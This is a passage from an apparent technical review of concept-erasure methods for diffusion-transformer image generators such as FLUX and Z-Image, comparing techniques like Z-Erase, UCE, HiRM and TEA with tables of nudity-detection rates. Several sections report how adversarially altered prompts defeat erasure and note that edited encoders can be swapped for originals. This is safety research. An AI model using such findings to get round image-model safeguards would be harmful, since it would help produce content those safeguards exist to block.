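The counterparts come from *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025), in which Shin, Hwang and colleagues examined the four parts in several MM-DiTs. Papers label the parts in conflicting ways. Shin and colleagues use "T2I" for the influence of text on the image, whereas *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) calls the same part "I2T" because image queries attend to text keys there.

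Changing $W_k$ and $W_v$ in a U-Net's cross-attention layers directly affects only the information that image features receive from the text. An MM-DiT has no separate layer for this. Its text keys and values are used to compute both $A_{IT}V_T$, which changes the image features, and $A_{TT}V_T$, which changes the text features that the next block receives.

Because text and image tokens share a softmax in an MM-DiT, suppressing a word also shifts attention to the image tokens. Suppose one image position gives 0.3 of its attention to "cat", 0.1 to the other words and 0.6 to image tokens. If training drives the weight on "cat" to zero and the rest keep their proportions, the other words end up with 0.14 and the image tokens with 0.86. The position then depends more on the surrounding image, and traces of the cat already there can keep spreading. In a U-Net's cross-attention, all the freed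 weight would go to other text tokens.

Even with joint attention, a word's effect seems to stay localised in the image. Shin and colleagues found that the text-to-image maps of MM-DiTs were better localised than those of SDXL, a larger U-Net model. When they swapped attention maps to change "blue daylight" to "red dawn" in a prompt about a house on a mountainside, the MM-DiTs made a clean local edit, whereas SDXL applied the change to the whole picture. However, the MM-DiT maps became noisier in larger models.

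### Text vectors that change from block to block

A block adds its output to the vectors it received. For the text tokens, this gives

$$T^{(\ell+1)} = T^{(\ell)} + F_\ell\big(T^{(\ell)},\, I^{(\ell)},\, t\big),$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for the attention and feed-forward layers of block $\ell$. The image vectors $I^{(\ell)}$ depend on the noise that the sampler started from, so after the first block the same prompt has different text vectors in different images. At the next sampling step the text starts again from the encoder's output. The changes therefore accumulate over blocks but not over steps.

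UCE, the least-squares method, solves for a new matrix from one fixed embedding per concept. Let $h_\ell(c, x_t, t)$ be the vector for concept $c$ that arrives at block $\ell$. A faithful version for an MM-DiT would have to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_t,\,t}\,\big\lVert h_\ell(c, x_t, t)\,W - h_\ell(c^*, x_t, t)\,W^{\text{old}} \big\rVert^2$$

plus a preservation term of the same form. One matrix then has to fit a cloud of vectors for each concept, and the editor has to run the whole model to collect them. Edits in different blocks also interact. A change to block 3 alters the text vectors that reach block 4, so a solution computed for block 4 from the original model is already out of date. In a U-Net, an editor can solve for each layer separately.

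*Prompt Reinjection* (2026) provides the best measurements of how far the text vectors move. One test counts how many of a token's nearest neighbours in the encoder's output are still its neighbours at a later block. This number fell steadily with depth in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1 dev. Another test used small classifiers to predict from a token's vector whether the word was a noun, an adjective, a spatial relation, a number or something else. Their accuracy also fell with depth in those two models and in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and it fell fastest for spatial relations. The paper suggests that the cause is the training loss, which compares only the image tokens with a correct answer. Training therefore does little to keep the text vectors recognisable once the information needed for the image has passed to the image tokens.

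*HeadRouter* (2024), a paper on image editing, reports that the attention weight on text tokens declines in deeper blocks. An edit to the text stream in those blocks may therefore come after the image tokens have absorbed the concept.

The classifier results cover word classes, though, and do not directly show whether "Van Gogh" is still recognisable at block 30. The classifiers also used vectors from a single sampling step, so the results do not separate changes caused by the particular image from changes that would occur with any image. This matters for erasure because, if the text vectors changed in the same way for every image, an editor could compute the change once per prompt and UCE would need little modification.

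An experiment in the same paper suggests that deep blocks still respond to the encoder's original vectors. The researchers generated images from one prompt while adding a small multiple (0.01 to 0.1) of a second prompt's initial text vectors to all but the earliest blocks. The prompts differed in a single attribute, and the images shifted towards the second prompt's version of it. The full method, which first rotates and rescales the early vectors to match each deeper block, raised the GenEval score by 6.48% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 5.64% for FLUX.1. A direction computed from the encoder's output therefore still has some effect deeper in the network, but it fits poorly without such an adjustment.

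An editor can avoid this problem by acting before the first block. Kumar and colleagues replace a layer between the text encoder and the transformer, where the text vectors do not yet depend on the image. In some models this layer is a projection of the token vectors, and in others it is a small network that processes a pooled summary of the prompt. *SHIFT* (2026) describes how this summary adjusts the normalisation inside the blocks of FLUX.1, and so influences the image without passing through attention as text tokens.

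### The text weights that remain

In dual-stream blocks, much as in a U-Net, the text projections $W_k^{\text{txt}}$ and $W_v^{\text{txt}}$ can be changed without altering any weight that processes image tokens. The U-Net methods need this property. *ConceptAttention* notes that FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 have separate learned query, key and value projections for prompt and image.

The text keys $K_T$ determine how strongly image and text tokens attend to a word, and the text values $V_T$ determine what those tokens receive from it. The text queries $Q_T$ appear only in the top half of the matrix, so changing them alters what the text tokens receive and affects the image only from the next block on.

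According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), EraseAnything, the 2025 predecessor of the method by Fan and colleagues, trains LoRAs on the text queries and keys in the dual-stream blocks. In *Uni-AdaVD*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) change only the text values, because swapping values between a cat prompt and a dog prompt in FLUX changed the animal much more than swapping keys did. Both methods act only on the text side of an attention operation that text and image share.

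### Removing a word's attention column

If $n$ is the position of a word in the prompt, column $n$ of $A$ contains the attention weights from every token to that word. Fan and colleagues found that in FLUX, which has no cross-attention layers, each word's column still corresponded to the places in the image that the word described. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for Z-Image, where "wristwatch" and "cherry blossoms" had distinct regions. The correspondence that Forget-Me-Not exploited in U-Nets therefore exists in transformers too.

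Setting the column to zero removes the word's contribution from every token's update. Both teams report that this erases the concept when the prompt names it plainly but fails when someone slightly alters the word. The procedure has to find the word by its position, and an altered word becomes different tokens, which the procedure does not look for. The text encoder can still give those tokens vectors close enough to the concept for the model to draw it.

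Jiang and colleagues measured this on Z-Image Turbo with 285 prompts for nudity. The unedited model produced nudity in 83.15% of cases, and the model with zeroed columns did so in 21.75%. With an established set of adversarially altered prompts, the rates rose to 92.63% and 82.81%. In three further attack settings, the zeroed model still produced nudity in at least 72.5% of cases.

Even for plain prompts, the evidence is mixed. Zeroing column $n$ after the softmax is equivalent to setting the value vector $v_n$ to zero, because both delete the term $A_{in}v_n$ from each sum. When Zhou and colleagues masked the value vectors of the content words in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the cartoon dog Snoopy disappeared, but in FLUX neither those words nor the end-of-text token reliably carried the whole concept. They attribute this to T5, which spreads information over all the words of a prompt. Fan and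 colleagues report the opposite finding on FLUX, but both groups present sample images rather than counts, so the choice of concepts and prompts may explain the disagreement.

The weakness against altered words also occurs in U-Nets, for example in the version of Concept Ablation that trains only the text embeddings. In either architecture, a method that works by looking up a word fails when the word is missing. Fan and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues therefore change the model's weights, using the attention column as a training loss. They also shuffle the word order so that the model does not learn to suppress one fixed position.

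### Single-stream models and the collapse into noise

A single-stream block stacks the text and image vectors into one matrix $H$ and multiplies them all by the same weights. *Z-Image* (2025), the technical report on a model with 6.15 billion parameters, gives parameter efficiency as the reason for this design. In this model, text and image each pass through a small two-block transformer before entering the shared backbone. Jiang and colleagues name Z-Image Turbo and HunyuanImage-3.0 as the only openly available image generators that are purely single-stream.

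With shared weights there is no $W_k^{\text{txt}}$ to edit. If an editor adds $\Delta W$ to a projection, its output becomes

$$H(W + \Delta W) = \begin{pmatrix} I\,W + I\,\Delta W \\ T\,W + T\,\Delta W \end{pmatrix}.$$

The term $T\,\Delta W$ is the intended edit. The term $I\,\Delta W$ changes the query, key or value of every image token for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the target. Jiang and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning with ESD or EraseAnything turned the model's images into noise. They tried several combinations of query, key and value weights, and restricted training to the three layers that responded most to the concept and then to only one, but the images broke down each time.

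The paper attributes the collapse to the shared projections, which is plausible, but some of its own results fit this explanation badly. Z-Image's feed-forward layers also process text and image with the same weights, yet training them had almost no effect on erasure, and the paper does not list them among the settings that collapsed. The failed settings do include the "context refiner", apparently the small text processor in front of the shared backbone. If that module handles only text, its failure must have another cause. Changing image-processing weights also does not always ruin the images. ESD-u trained a U-Net's self-attention layers, which never process text, without turning the images into noise.

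Distillation may contribute to the collapse. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) describes Z-Image Turbo as a version trained to produce an image in 8 steps, where the base model takes 50. Each Turbo step makes a larger change, and fewer steps remain to correct an error. Running the same fine-tuning on the base model at several learning rates would show how much of the collapse comes from the shared weights.

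### Z-Erase: a gate for the text tokens

Jiang and colleagues prevent the collapse by applying the trained change only to text tokens. Let $S_T$ be a diagonal matrix with 0 for every image token and 1 for every text token. Each projection becomes

$$H' = HW + S_T\,H\,\Delta W,$$

so image tokens still go through $W$ while text tokens go through $W + \Delta W$. The gate in effect gives a single-stream block the separate text weights of a dual-stream block. The images can still change, because image tokens attend to the altered text keys and values.

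This solution prevents the developer from merging $\Delta W$ into $W$, because $\Delta W$ would then apply to image tokens too. The edit therefore remains a removable component.

Within the gate, Z-Erase trains a LoRA on two objectives. The erasure loss $\mathcal{L}_{er}$ combines the sum of the attention in the target word's columns with ESD's loss, which is computed on velocities instead of noise, with $\eta = 2$. The preservation loss $\mathcal{L}_{pr}$ measures how far the edited model's velocity predictions differ from the original model's for the empty prompt and for a set of unrelated concepts.

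Adding the two losses with fixed weights tends either to leave the concept in place or to damage the images. Z-Erase instead limits the damage at each training step. Write $g_e$ and $g_p$ for the gradients of the erasure and preservation losses. The method looks for an update direction $d$ that solves

$$\max_d\; g_e\cdot d - \tfrac12\lVert d\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_p\cdot d \ge -\varepsilon,$$

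and then subtracts $\alpha d$ from the weights, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. To first order, the preservation loss changes by $-\alpha\,g_p\cdot d$, so the constraint stops it from rising by more than $\alpha\varepsilon$ in one step. The solution is

$$d = g_e + \lambda\,g_p, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{-\,g_e\cdot g_p - \varepsilon}{\lVert g_p\rVert^2}\right).$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily the constraint penalizes damage to other content. It is zero unless the two gradients conflict by more than the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

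In an invented example, the gradients are $g_e = (2, 0)$ and $g_p = (-1, 1)$, with $\varepsilon = 0.4$. Their dot product is $-2$, so following $g_e$ alone would exceed the limit. The formula gives $\lambda = (2 - 0.4)/2 = 0.8$ and $d = (1.2, 0.8)$. Then $g_p \cdot d = -0.4$, which is exactly the limit, and the step makes 60% as much erasure progress as the unrestricted step ($g_e \cdot d = 2.4$ instead of 4).

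Computing both gradients separately would double the cost of training. Z-Erase therefore estimates $\lambda$ from the preservation loss itself:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \beta\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_{pr}(\theta_{t-1}) - \mathcal{L}_{pr}(\theta_t)}{\alpha} + \varepsilon\right).$$

If the loss has just risen by more than $\alpha\varepsilon$, the bracket is negative and $\lambda$ goes up, so the next update gives more weight to preservation. Otherwise $\lambda$ goes down. Fan and colleagues use the same rule in EraseAnything++. Training takes about 35 minutes per concept on one GPU, compared with 20 for ordinary fine-tuning.

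Over a whole run, the cap adds up to roughly the number of steps times $\alpha\varepsilon$, which is 0.001 with the paper's values for nudity (1,000 steps, $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$). However, the proof assumes plain gradient steps, and the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. The estimate of $\lambda$ also reacts only after damage has occurred. The preservation loss covers only the empty prompt and the listed concepts, so the cap gives no guarantee for other concepts, a limitation that UCE shares.

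### How Z-Erase compares with the adapted methods

Jiang and colleagues ran the older methods on Z-Image Turbo inside the same gate, because the fine-tuned methods collapsed without it. They tested nudity erasure on the 4,703 I2P prompts, using NudeNet to detect nudity, and measured FID and CLIP score on 10,000 everyday captions. The Concept Ablation row shows the better of its two variants.

| | NudeNet detections | FID | CLIP score |
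|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 649 | 26.33 | 31.47 |
| ESD-x | 381 | 31.44 | 27.65 |
| ESD-u | 362 | 31.96 | 27.13 |
| Concept Ablation | 333 | 29.30 | 29.05 |
| EraseAnything | 294 | 26.63 | 31.10 |
| MACE | 199 | 28.75 | 30.48 |
| Z-Erase | 161 | 26.46 | 31.25 |
| UCE | 157 | 38.38 | 21.66 |

UCE has four fewer detections than Z-Erase, but its CLIP score drops by almost ten points. Images that no longer match their captions may contain few people, so UCE's low count is probably due partly to broken images. Z-Erase removes 75% of the detections with hardly any change in the other two columns.

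The gate also alters the baseline methods. In a U-Net, most of the weights that ESD-u trains process only the image, and the gate blocks changes to image processing. This may be why ESD-x and ESD-u, which differed widely on Stable Diffusion 1.4, score almost the same here. EraseAnything is the method in the table most similar to Z-Erase. It uses similar erasure losses but balances them against preservation differently, and it leaves 294 detections, compared with 161 for Z-Erase.

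Removing the attention-column term from Z-Erase raised the count from 161 to 235 and barely affected FID. So the column is useful as a training signal, even though zeroing it at run time makes a fragile filter. Removing the preservation loss lowered the count to 148 but raised FID to 30.04.

Results for other concepts are weaker. On 50 celebrities, a CLIP-based measure of recognition fell from 33.91 to 23.52 for the erased faces, but also from 32.24 to 28.34 for faces that should have been preserved. On ten everyday objects, recognition of the erased object fell only from 24.7 to 23.1. Jiang and colleagues rate each method by subtracting its score for erased concepts from its score for retained ones. They report 7.4 for Z-Erase on objects, but their own scores of 28.9 for retained objects and 23.1 for erased ones give 5.8, slightly below the 6.0 of ESD-u.

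The nudity result also held on HunyuanImage-3.0 with the same settings. Nudity detections fell from 628 to 145, compared with 231 with EraseAnything, while FID rose only from 23.1 to 23.6.

### Why FLUX.1 escapes the collapse

Shin and colleagues count 19 dual-stream blocks in FLUX.1, with about 340 million parameters each, followed by 38 single-stream blocks with about 141 million each. The single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for text and image, therefore make up two thirds of the blocks and hold roughly 45% of the parameters. If sharing weights were enough to make fine-tuning collapse, FLUX.1 should be vulnerable too.

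FLUX has probably avoided collapse because the successful erasure methods don't change its shared weights. EraseAnything trains only text projections in the first 19 blocks. Jiang and colleagues also say that EraseAnything and Minimalist Concept Erasure work on FLUX by tuning the separate prompt branches. The 38 single-stream blocks keep their original weights and receive text vectors from which training has already removed much of the concept.

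Success on FLUX.1 therefore neither confirms nor refutes the shared-weights explanation. Training ESD only on the single-stream blocks of FLUX.1 would be a more direct test. If those images turned to noise too, distillation to 8 steps could not be the cause, because FLUX.1 dev is not distilled to 8 steps. If they did not, the collapse in Z-Image Turbo would have to come from something specific to that model or to how Jiang and colleagues trained it.

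The answer matters for newer models, some of which have few dual-stream blocks. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a family of generators modelled on FLUX.2 klein, a successor to FLUX.1. The smallest model in the family has only four dual-stream blocks, so an editor who needs separate text projections could edit only those four.

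## Text encoders that read words in context

A method that intervenes before the first transformer block still has to find the concept in the text encoder's output. Li and colleagues expect this to be harder with T5 because its vectors depend on context, but CLIP's vectors do too. The two encoders differ in which words can affect a given word's vector and in their training.

### How each encoder builds a token's vector

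Both encoders start with a fixed vector for each token and pass it through a stack of attention layers, which add information from other tokens. Leaving out the details of a layer, the update for token $i$ is

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \sum_{j \in N(i)} A_{ij}\, W_v h_j^{(\ell)},$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of tokens that can influence token $i$. In CLIP this set contains only the token itself and the tokens before it, an arrangement called causal attention. In T5's encoder it contains every token in the prompt.

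CLIP gives "house" the same vector in "a house in the style of Van Gogh" as in "a house in the style of Monet", because the painter's name comes after it. T5 can give "house" a different vector in each prompt. If the name comes first, as in "Van Gogh's painting of a house", CLIP's vector for "house" can also contain information about the painter.

CLIP summarises each caption in one vector, taken from the end-of-text token. Training pulls this vector towards the vector of the matching image and away from those of other images. With causal attention, the end-of-text token can use information from the entire caption, and training favours encoding whatever helps to identify the matching image.

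The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that T5 is trained by replacing random stretches of text with special tokens and having the model predict the missing words. The text came from C4, a collection of English web pages that *Aligned at the Start* (2024) puts at around 750 GB. During training, the decoder that predicts the missing words can draw on every position in the encoder's output, so information about "Van Gogh" does not have to stay at the position of the name. A trace of it at "style" or "house" is just as useful to the decoder, which is probably why T5 spreads a concept over neighbouring tokens.

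The masking experiments of Zhou and colleagues fit this description. Masking removed the cartoon dog Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4's images, but not reliably from FLUX's. They also found that for nudity, unlike Snoopy, masking the end-of-text tokens in Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked better than masking the content words, presumably because several words together often imply nudity and CLIP combines them near the end.

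Their erasure method therefore represents the target concept in three ways. With CLIP, it uses the vector of the name's last token for a named object, and averages the vectors from that token to the end-of-text token for a diffuse concept such as nudity. With T5, it averages the vectors of all tokens in the target phrase except padding and the end-of-text token.

The results do not show how much the T5 average helps. On FLUX, the nudity count was 146 with the new method and 291 with the team's earlier method, which used only a CLIP representation. But on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has no T5, the count fell by a larger proportion, from 95 to 26. The new method also sets its strength separately for each layer, which may explain much of the gain in both models.

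Even CLIP mixes enough information between words to disturb a precise edit. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) gives the example "An image of Church", in which the vector for "Church" also carries weak information from the words before it. The paper says that this mixing and the effect of a token's position are why its edit slightly changes concepts it should leave unchanged. MACE's puppy example is a stronger case of the same mixing, since the puppy still appeared after its word vector was replaced.

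### An edited matrix in a new sentence

The invented example for UCE shows what a change of context does to a closed-form edit. There, "Van Gogh" had the vector $(1, 0)$, and the edited matrix turned it into $(0, 1)$, the output of "art". Suppose that in another sentence the encoder gives the name the vector $(0.8, 0.6)$. The edited matrix then returns

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 \\ 0.95 \end{pmatrix}.$$

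The original matrix would have left the vector at $(0.8, 0.6)$. Of the 0.8 along the erased direction, 0.45 remains, or 56%.

The editor could add the second vector to the list of embeddings to edit. Solving the least-squares problem again, with Monet still on the preservation list, lowers the remainder from 0.45 to 0.27. It also lowers the first entry of Monet's output from 0.6 to 0.40, because a matrix for two dimensions cannot satisfy three conditions at once. T5's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so an editor can satisfy far more conditions there. It is harder to collect enough sentences to cover the ways the vector can vary, and to do the same for neighbouring words that carry part of the concept.

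The most important quantity for UCE is therefore how much a name's vector changes between real prompts in T5 compared with CLIP. One could measure this without generating images, by putting the same name into a few hundred sentences and comparing the spread of its vectors in the two encoders.

### The nearest words to "nude"

Fan and colleagues conclude from different evidence that T5's embeddings are unreliable for judging the similarity of single words. They compared its embedding of "nude" with those of the more than 30,000 entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary. The three closest by cosine similarity were "lean", "deer" and "girl", whereas three chatbots gave sensible synonyms, such as "naked" and "unclothed".

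The comparison has no result for CLIP, so it cannot show that T5 is worse. The chatbots also did a different task, because they answered a question about synonyms and their internal vectors were not compared. The vocabulary is an awkward set of candidates because it includes word fragments, and a synonym that the tokenizer splits into several pieces can't rank first.

A single word is also a poor test of T5, which was trained to fill gaps in running text, because the word alone provides almost no context for its vector. A fairer test would put "nude", "naked" and "deer" into the same sentences, check which pairs have similar vectors, and do the same with CLIP.

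T5 must also preserve the distinction between nudes and deer in some form, because FLUX does not generate one in place of the other. FLUX receives only a summary vector from CLIP, so most of the detail in its pictures has to come from T5. The denoising network can use features of a vector that cosine similarity does not reveal.

Fan and colleagues use the result only to decide how to pick the concepts their method should preserve during training. Picking these by embedding similarity would be risky if the similarities are poor, so they have GPT-4o suggest unrelated concepts and take synonyms of the target from NLTK, a language-processing library. This is a sensible precaution, even if the test provides little evidence about whether T5's output can be edited.

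They also describe CLIP as suited to individual words and T5 to whole sentences. The training objectives suggest a less clear division, since CLIP's loss compares one vector per caption and T5's loss scores how well it predicts individual missing tokens.

### Are T5's embeddings 18 times larger?

The same paper states that T5's embeddings are about 18 times larger than CLIP's, which makes some methods too expensive. The figure comes from multiplying the number of positions by the width of each vector:

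$$\frac{256 \times 4096}{77 \times 768} \approx 17.7.$$

The widths differ by a factor of 5.3. The rest of the difference comes from the maximum prompt length, which is adjustable. With the 512 positions that FLUX.1 dev allows, the ratio would be 35. In either encoder, a short prompt leaves most of these positions filled with padding.

The size of the matrix that UCE inverts depends on the width of the text embeddings, not the number of positions. Inverting a matrix with 4,096 rows instead of 768 takes roughly 150 times as many operations, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the width. This isn't a serious obstacle, since the inversion happens once and involves no image generation.

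Fan and colleagues were discussing a different method, EAP, which selects prompts adversarially during training. They say this selection takes too much compute to be practical with T5. But comparing one T5 vector with 30,000 others takes about 123 million multiplications, far fewer than one pass through FLUX's 12 billion parameters with thousands of tokens. If a method has to try its candidates in the generator, the compute it needs will depend mostly on the generator's size.

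### DeepFloyd, a U-Net with a T5 encoder

Testing a U-Net that uses T5 makes it possible to separate the effects of the encoder from those of the backbone. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) tried closed-form edits on one such model, DeepFloyd, and on four U-Net models with CLIP encoders: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, SDXL and OpenJourney.

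Their method, LocoEdit, is a relative of UCE that changes only a few adjacent cross-attention layers. The editor writes pairs of prompts, such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh" and the same prompt with "a painting" in place of the artist. From each prompt the method takes one vector, that of the last token of the subject. Stacking these vectors gives the matrices $X_{\text{orig}}$ and $X_{\text{target}}$, and the new key matrix minimises

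$$\lVert X_{\text{orig}} W - X_{\text{target}} W^{\text{old}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W^{\text{old}} \rVert^2 .$$

The value matrix is edited in the same way. In the four models that use CLIP, the edits removed styles, altered trademarked characters and updated facts such as the identity of the British monarch. The edited DeepFloyd model produced images with no recognisable content.

Basu and colleagues attribute the problem to T5. In CLIP, the last token of the subject can collect information from all the tokens before it, so mapping one vector per prompt is enough. In T5, later tokens also hold information about the subject, and the edit does not change them. They suspected that mapping every token instead would destroy too much information. However, MACE's first stage remaps the surrounding words in a similar way in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the model still generates normal images.

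The experiment is the best evidence that the encoder can cause problems without a transformer backbone, but the explanation does not quite match the result. If T5 spread "Van Gogh" over several tokens and the edit changed only one of them, the style should survive in an otherwise normal picture. The images were meaningless instead, which suggests that the edit damaged the model's response to many tokens. One possible cause is the penalty $\lambda$, which the team set to 0.01 for every model. How strongly it restrains the edit depends on the scale of the encoder's vectors, so a value chosen for CLIP may be wrong for T5.

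DeepFloyd's U-Net also differs from Stable Diffusion's. In DeepFloyd, the layers that control a concept changed from prompt to prompt, which makes any edit to a few fixed layers less reliable. The paper lists DeepFloyd's text projections under names like "add_k_proj", where Stable Diffusion has separate cross-attention layers. These names suggest that DeepFloyd appends the text keys to the image's own keys in one attention operation, so that text and image share a softmax, as in an MM-DiT. If so, DeepFloyd's backbone differs from those of the other four models, even though all five are U-Nets. The evidence for the failure consists of sample images, with no counts.

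T5 does not by itself cause closed-form edits to reduce the output to nonsense, though it may well make them less complete. When Zhou and colleagues applied UCE, the nudity count fell from 460 to 162 on FLUX (65%) and from 351 to 131 on Stable Diffusion 3 (63%), compared with a reduction of 86% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CLIP score on everyday captions dropped by less than one point on both transformers, so the images still matched their prompts.

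Stable Diffusion 3 would allow a cleaner test than DeepFloyd. Esser and colleagues sometimes blanked the output of each of its three text encoders, independently, during training, so the model can generate images without T5. A researcher could apply UCE to the same network with T5 on and off, and compare how much of the concept remains.

### Changing only CLIP in FLUX

FLUX.1 dev has a CLIP encoder as well, and one method edits nothing else. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, call it HiRM. It trains the first block of CLIP's text encoder, but computes the loss on the output of the last block. For a prompt that contains the target concept, the random-direction version minimises

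$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert h_t^{(L)} - s\,\hat r_t \big\rVert^2,$$

where $h_t^{(L)}$ is the final vector at position $t$, $\hat r_t$ is a random vector of length one and $s$ sets the size of the target. Prompts about nudity thus end up with vectors that have no particular meaning. A second version replaces the random vectors with those of a broader concept, such as "painting" for Van Gogh.

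Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1 dev use the same kind of CLIP encoder, so Lee and colleagues could put the edited encoder into FLUX without further training. The table gives the share of the random-direction version's images in which NudeNet detected nudity. All the sets except I2P contain adversarial prompts.

| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4, before and after | Reduction | FLUX.1 dev, before and after | Reduction |
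|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.80% to 0.96% | 95% | 4.49% to 3.23% | 28% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.90% to 8.00% | 88% | 25.40% to 9.70% | 62% |
| Ring-A-Bell, 16 | 95.79% to 0.00% | 100% | 88.42% to 37.89% | 57% |
| Ring-A-Bell, 77 | 89.47% to 0.00% | 100% | 87.37% to 44.21% | 49% |

Lee and colleagues summarise the FLUX results as a reduction of nearly 50%. That is fair for the adversarial prompts, but the reduction is only 28% on ordinary prompts.

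The edit works even though T5 still supplies FLUX with the unedited words. CLIP contributes only the summary vector, which directly rescales and shifts the activations inside every block. This vector cannot specify where each object goes, but it can carry the general subject of a prompt. That seems to be a substantial part of the signal for nudity, because nudity affects the whole picture. A named face or a small object might depend more on T5's tokens, but the FLUX results cover only nudity.

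In Stable Diffusion 1.4, CLIP is the only text encoder, so the edit removes nearly all nudity. The nudity that remains in FLUX roughly indicates how much T5 can convey on its own. The larger effect on adversarial prompts may occur because researchers developed those prompts against models that rely on CLIP.

Not every edit to CLIP achieves HiRM's result. Diff-QuickFix, an older closed-form method that changes one matrix in the same first block, lowered the I2P rate from 17.80% to 2.02% in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only from 4.49% to 4.44% in FLUX. HiRM also works well alongside edits to the denoising network. EraseAnything alone had a rate of 29.47% on the first Ring-A-Bell set and 2.64% on I2P. Adding HiRM's edited CLIP encoder lowered these to 3.16% and 1.57%, and the CLIP score stayed at 0.305. This improvement suggests that erasing a concept from the text tokens leaves some of it in the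 summary vector.

### Retraining the encoders

Editing the encoders avoids having to collect vectors for every context, because training can run whole prompts through them. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the text encoder and leaves the denoising network unchanged. For nudity, it uses 50 prompts with the concept and five harmless versions of each, such as "a woman in summer dress in garden", all written by a language model. A second, small network, the discriminator, learns to tell from a token's vector which kind of prompt it came from. The encoder is trained to produce vectors that the discriminator can't tell apart, while another loss keeps the vectors of the harmless prompts close to their original values.

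The reasoning behind TEA does not depend on the backbone. A frozen denoising network knows a prompt only through the encoder's output. Let $R_c$ be the probability that the model draws the concept when the prompt asks for it, and $R_a$ the probability for harmless prompts. Farashah and colleagues prove that

$$R_c \le R_a + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H},$$

where $d_{\mathcal H}$ measures how well the best classifier in a suitable class can separate the encoder's outputs for the two kinds of prompt. If no classifier can separate them, the model draws the concept no more often than it does for harmless prompts. The method itself falls somewhat short of this condition. The bound concerns the full output for a prompt, but the discriminator judges one token at a time, and a combination of tokens can reveal what no single token does. The bound also covers only prompts like those in the training distribution.

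TEA trains on all of a prompt's tokens except padding, so it does not require locating the concept in T5's output. Farashah and colleagues compared it with two other text-side methods. SAFREE leaves the weights unchanged and projects prompt vectors away from an unsafe subspace, and DES, like TEA, fine-tunes the encoder. The figures are average success rates over three sets of adversarial prompts for nudity.

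| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Reduction | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.58% | | 42.79% | |
| SAFREE | 55.58% | 40% | 25.10% | 41% |
| DES | 1.18% | 99% | 24.86% | 42% |
| TEA | 1.14% | 99% | 7.49% | 82% |

SAFREE is a direct test of Li and colleagues' claim because it relies on a linear operation in the space of text vectors. It removes the same share of nudity in both models, which does not support the claim. DES and TEA were nearly perfect on the older model, but both leave more nudity behind on the newer one.

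The results for artistic style fit the claim better. Farashah and colleagues used LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, to compare pictures before and after the removal of Van Gogh's style. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAFREE changed pictures in his style by 0.39 and those in other artists' styles by 0.25. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large the figures were 0.41 and 0.49, so SAFREE changed the other artists' styles more than Van Gogh's. TEA still changed Van Gogh's style more on that model, by 0.46 compared with 0.26. If T5 makes the direction that represents a name less distinct, one would expect a projection like SAFREE's to affect other painters too, but the two generators also differ in many ways besides their encoders.

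TEA's stronger erasure on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large came with a drop in CLIP score on everyday captions, from 32.25 to 31.13, compared with 31.88 for SAFREE. Farashah and colleagues also put the retrained encoders into FLUX.1 dev without further training, and they report lower attack success on all three sets.

The portability of edited text encoders is a drawback in open models, because CLIP and T5 are separate public networks and anyone with the model files can replace the edited encoders with the originals.

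### Language models as encoders

Z-Image, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 take their text vectors from large language models instead of CLIP or T5. These models normally use causal attention, so a word's vector depends only on what comes before it, as in CLIP. If closed-form edits fail with T5 because its attention runs in both directions, they should work better with these encoders. Like T5, though, these models get their basic training by predicting text, a task that doesn't link words to images.

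The advantage of causal attention may not last beyond the encoder, because joint attention lets text tokens take information from later ones. After the first block, the vector for "house" can contain information about "Van Gogh" whichever encoder produced it. A causal encoder could therefore help with an edit made before the first block, but it would help much less with an edit to the text projections in deeper blocks.

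The results on Z-Image Turbo agree with this. UCE made the model's images much less faithful to their captions, so a causal encoder did not make the closed-form edit safe. However, Jiang and colleagues did not vary the encoder, and the model's shared weights could equally be the cause.

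## Where a concept is stored in the network

When Li and colleagues call a concept "deeply embedded" in an MM-DiT, they could mean three things. The concept may be spread over many layers, so that editing a few of them leaves the rest intact. The weights that matter may be many blocks away from the text input. Or the concept may be hard to shift by changing the prompt, wherever it is stored. Li and colleagues do not distinguish these meanings, but only the last can be tested with a negative prompt. The other two are claims about location, which researchers can investigate in several ways.

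### Causal tracing

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing from research on language models and applied it to Stable Diffusion. The technique compares three runs on the same caption:

1. In the clean run, the model draws "A house in the style of Van Gogh" as usual, and the researchers save the activations of each layer at each sampling step.
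2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word vector for "Van Gogh", and the picture loses the style.
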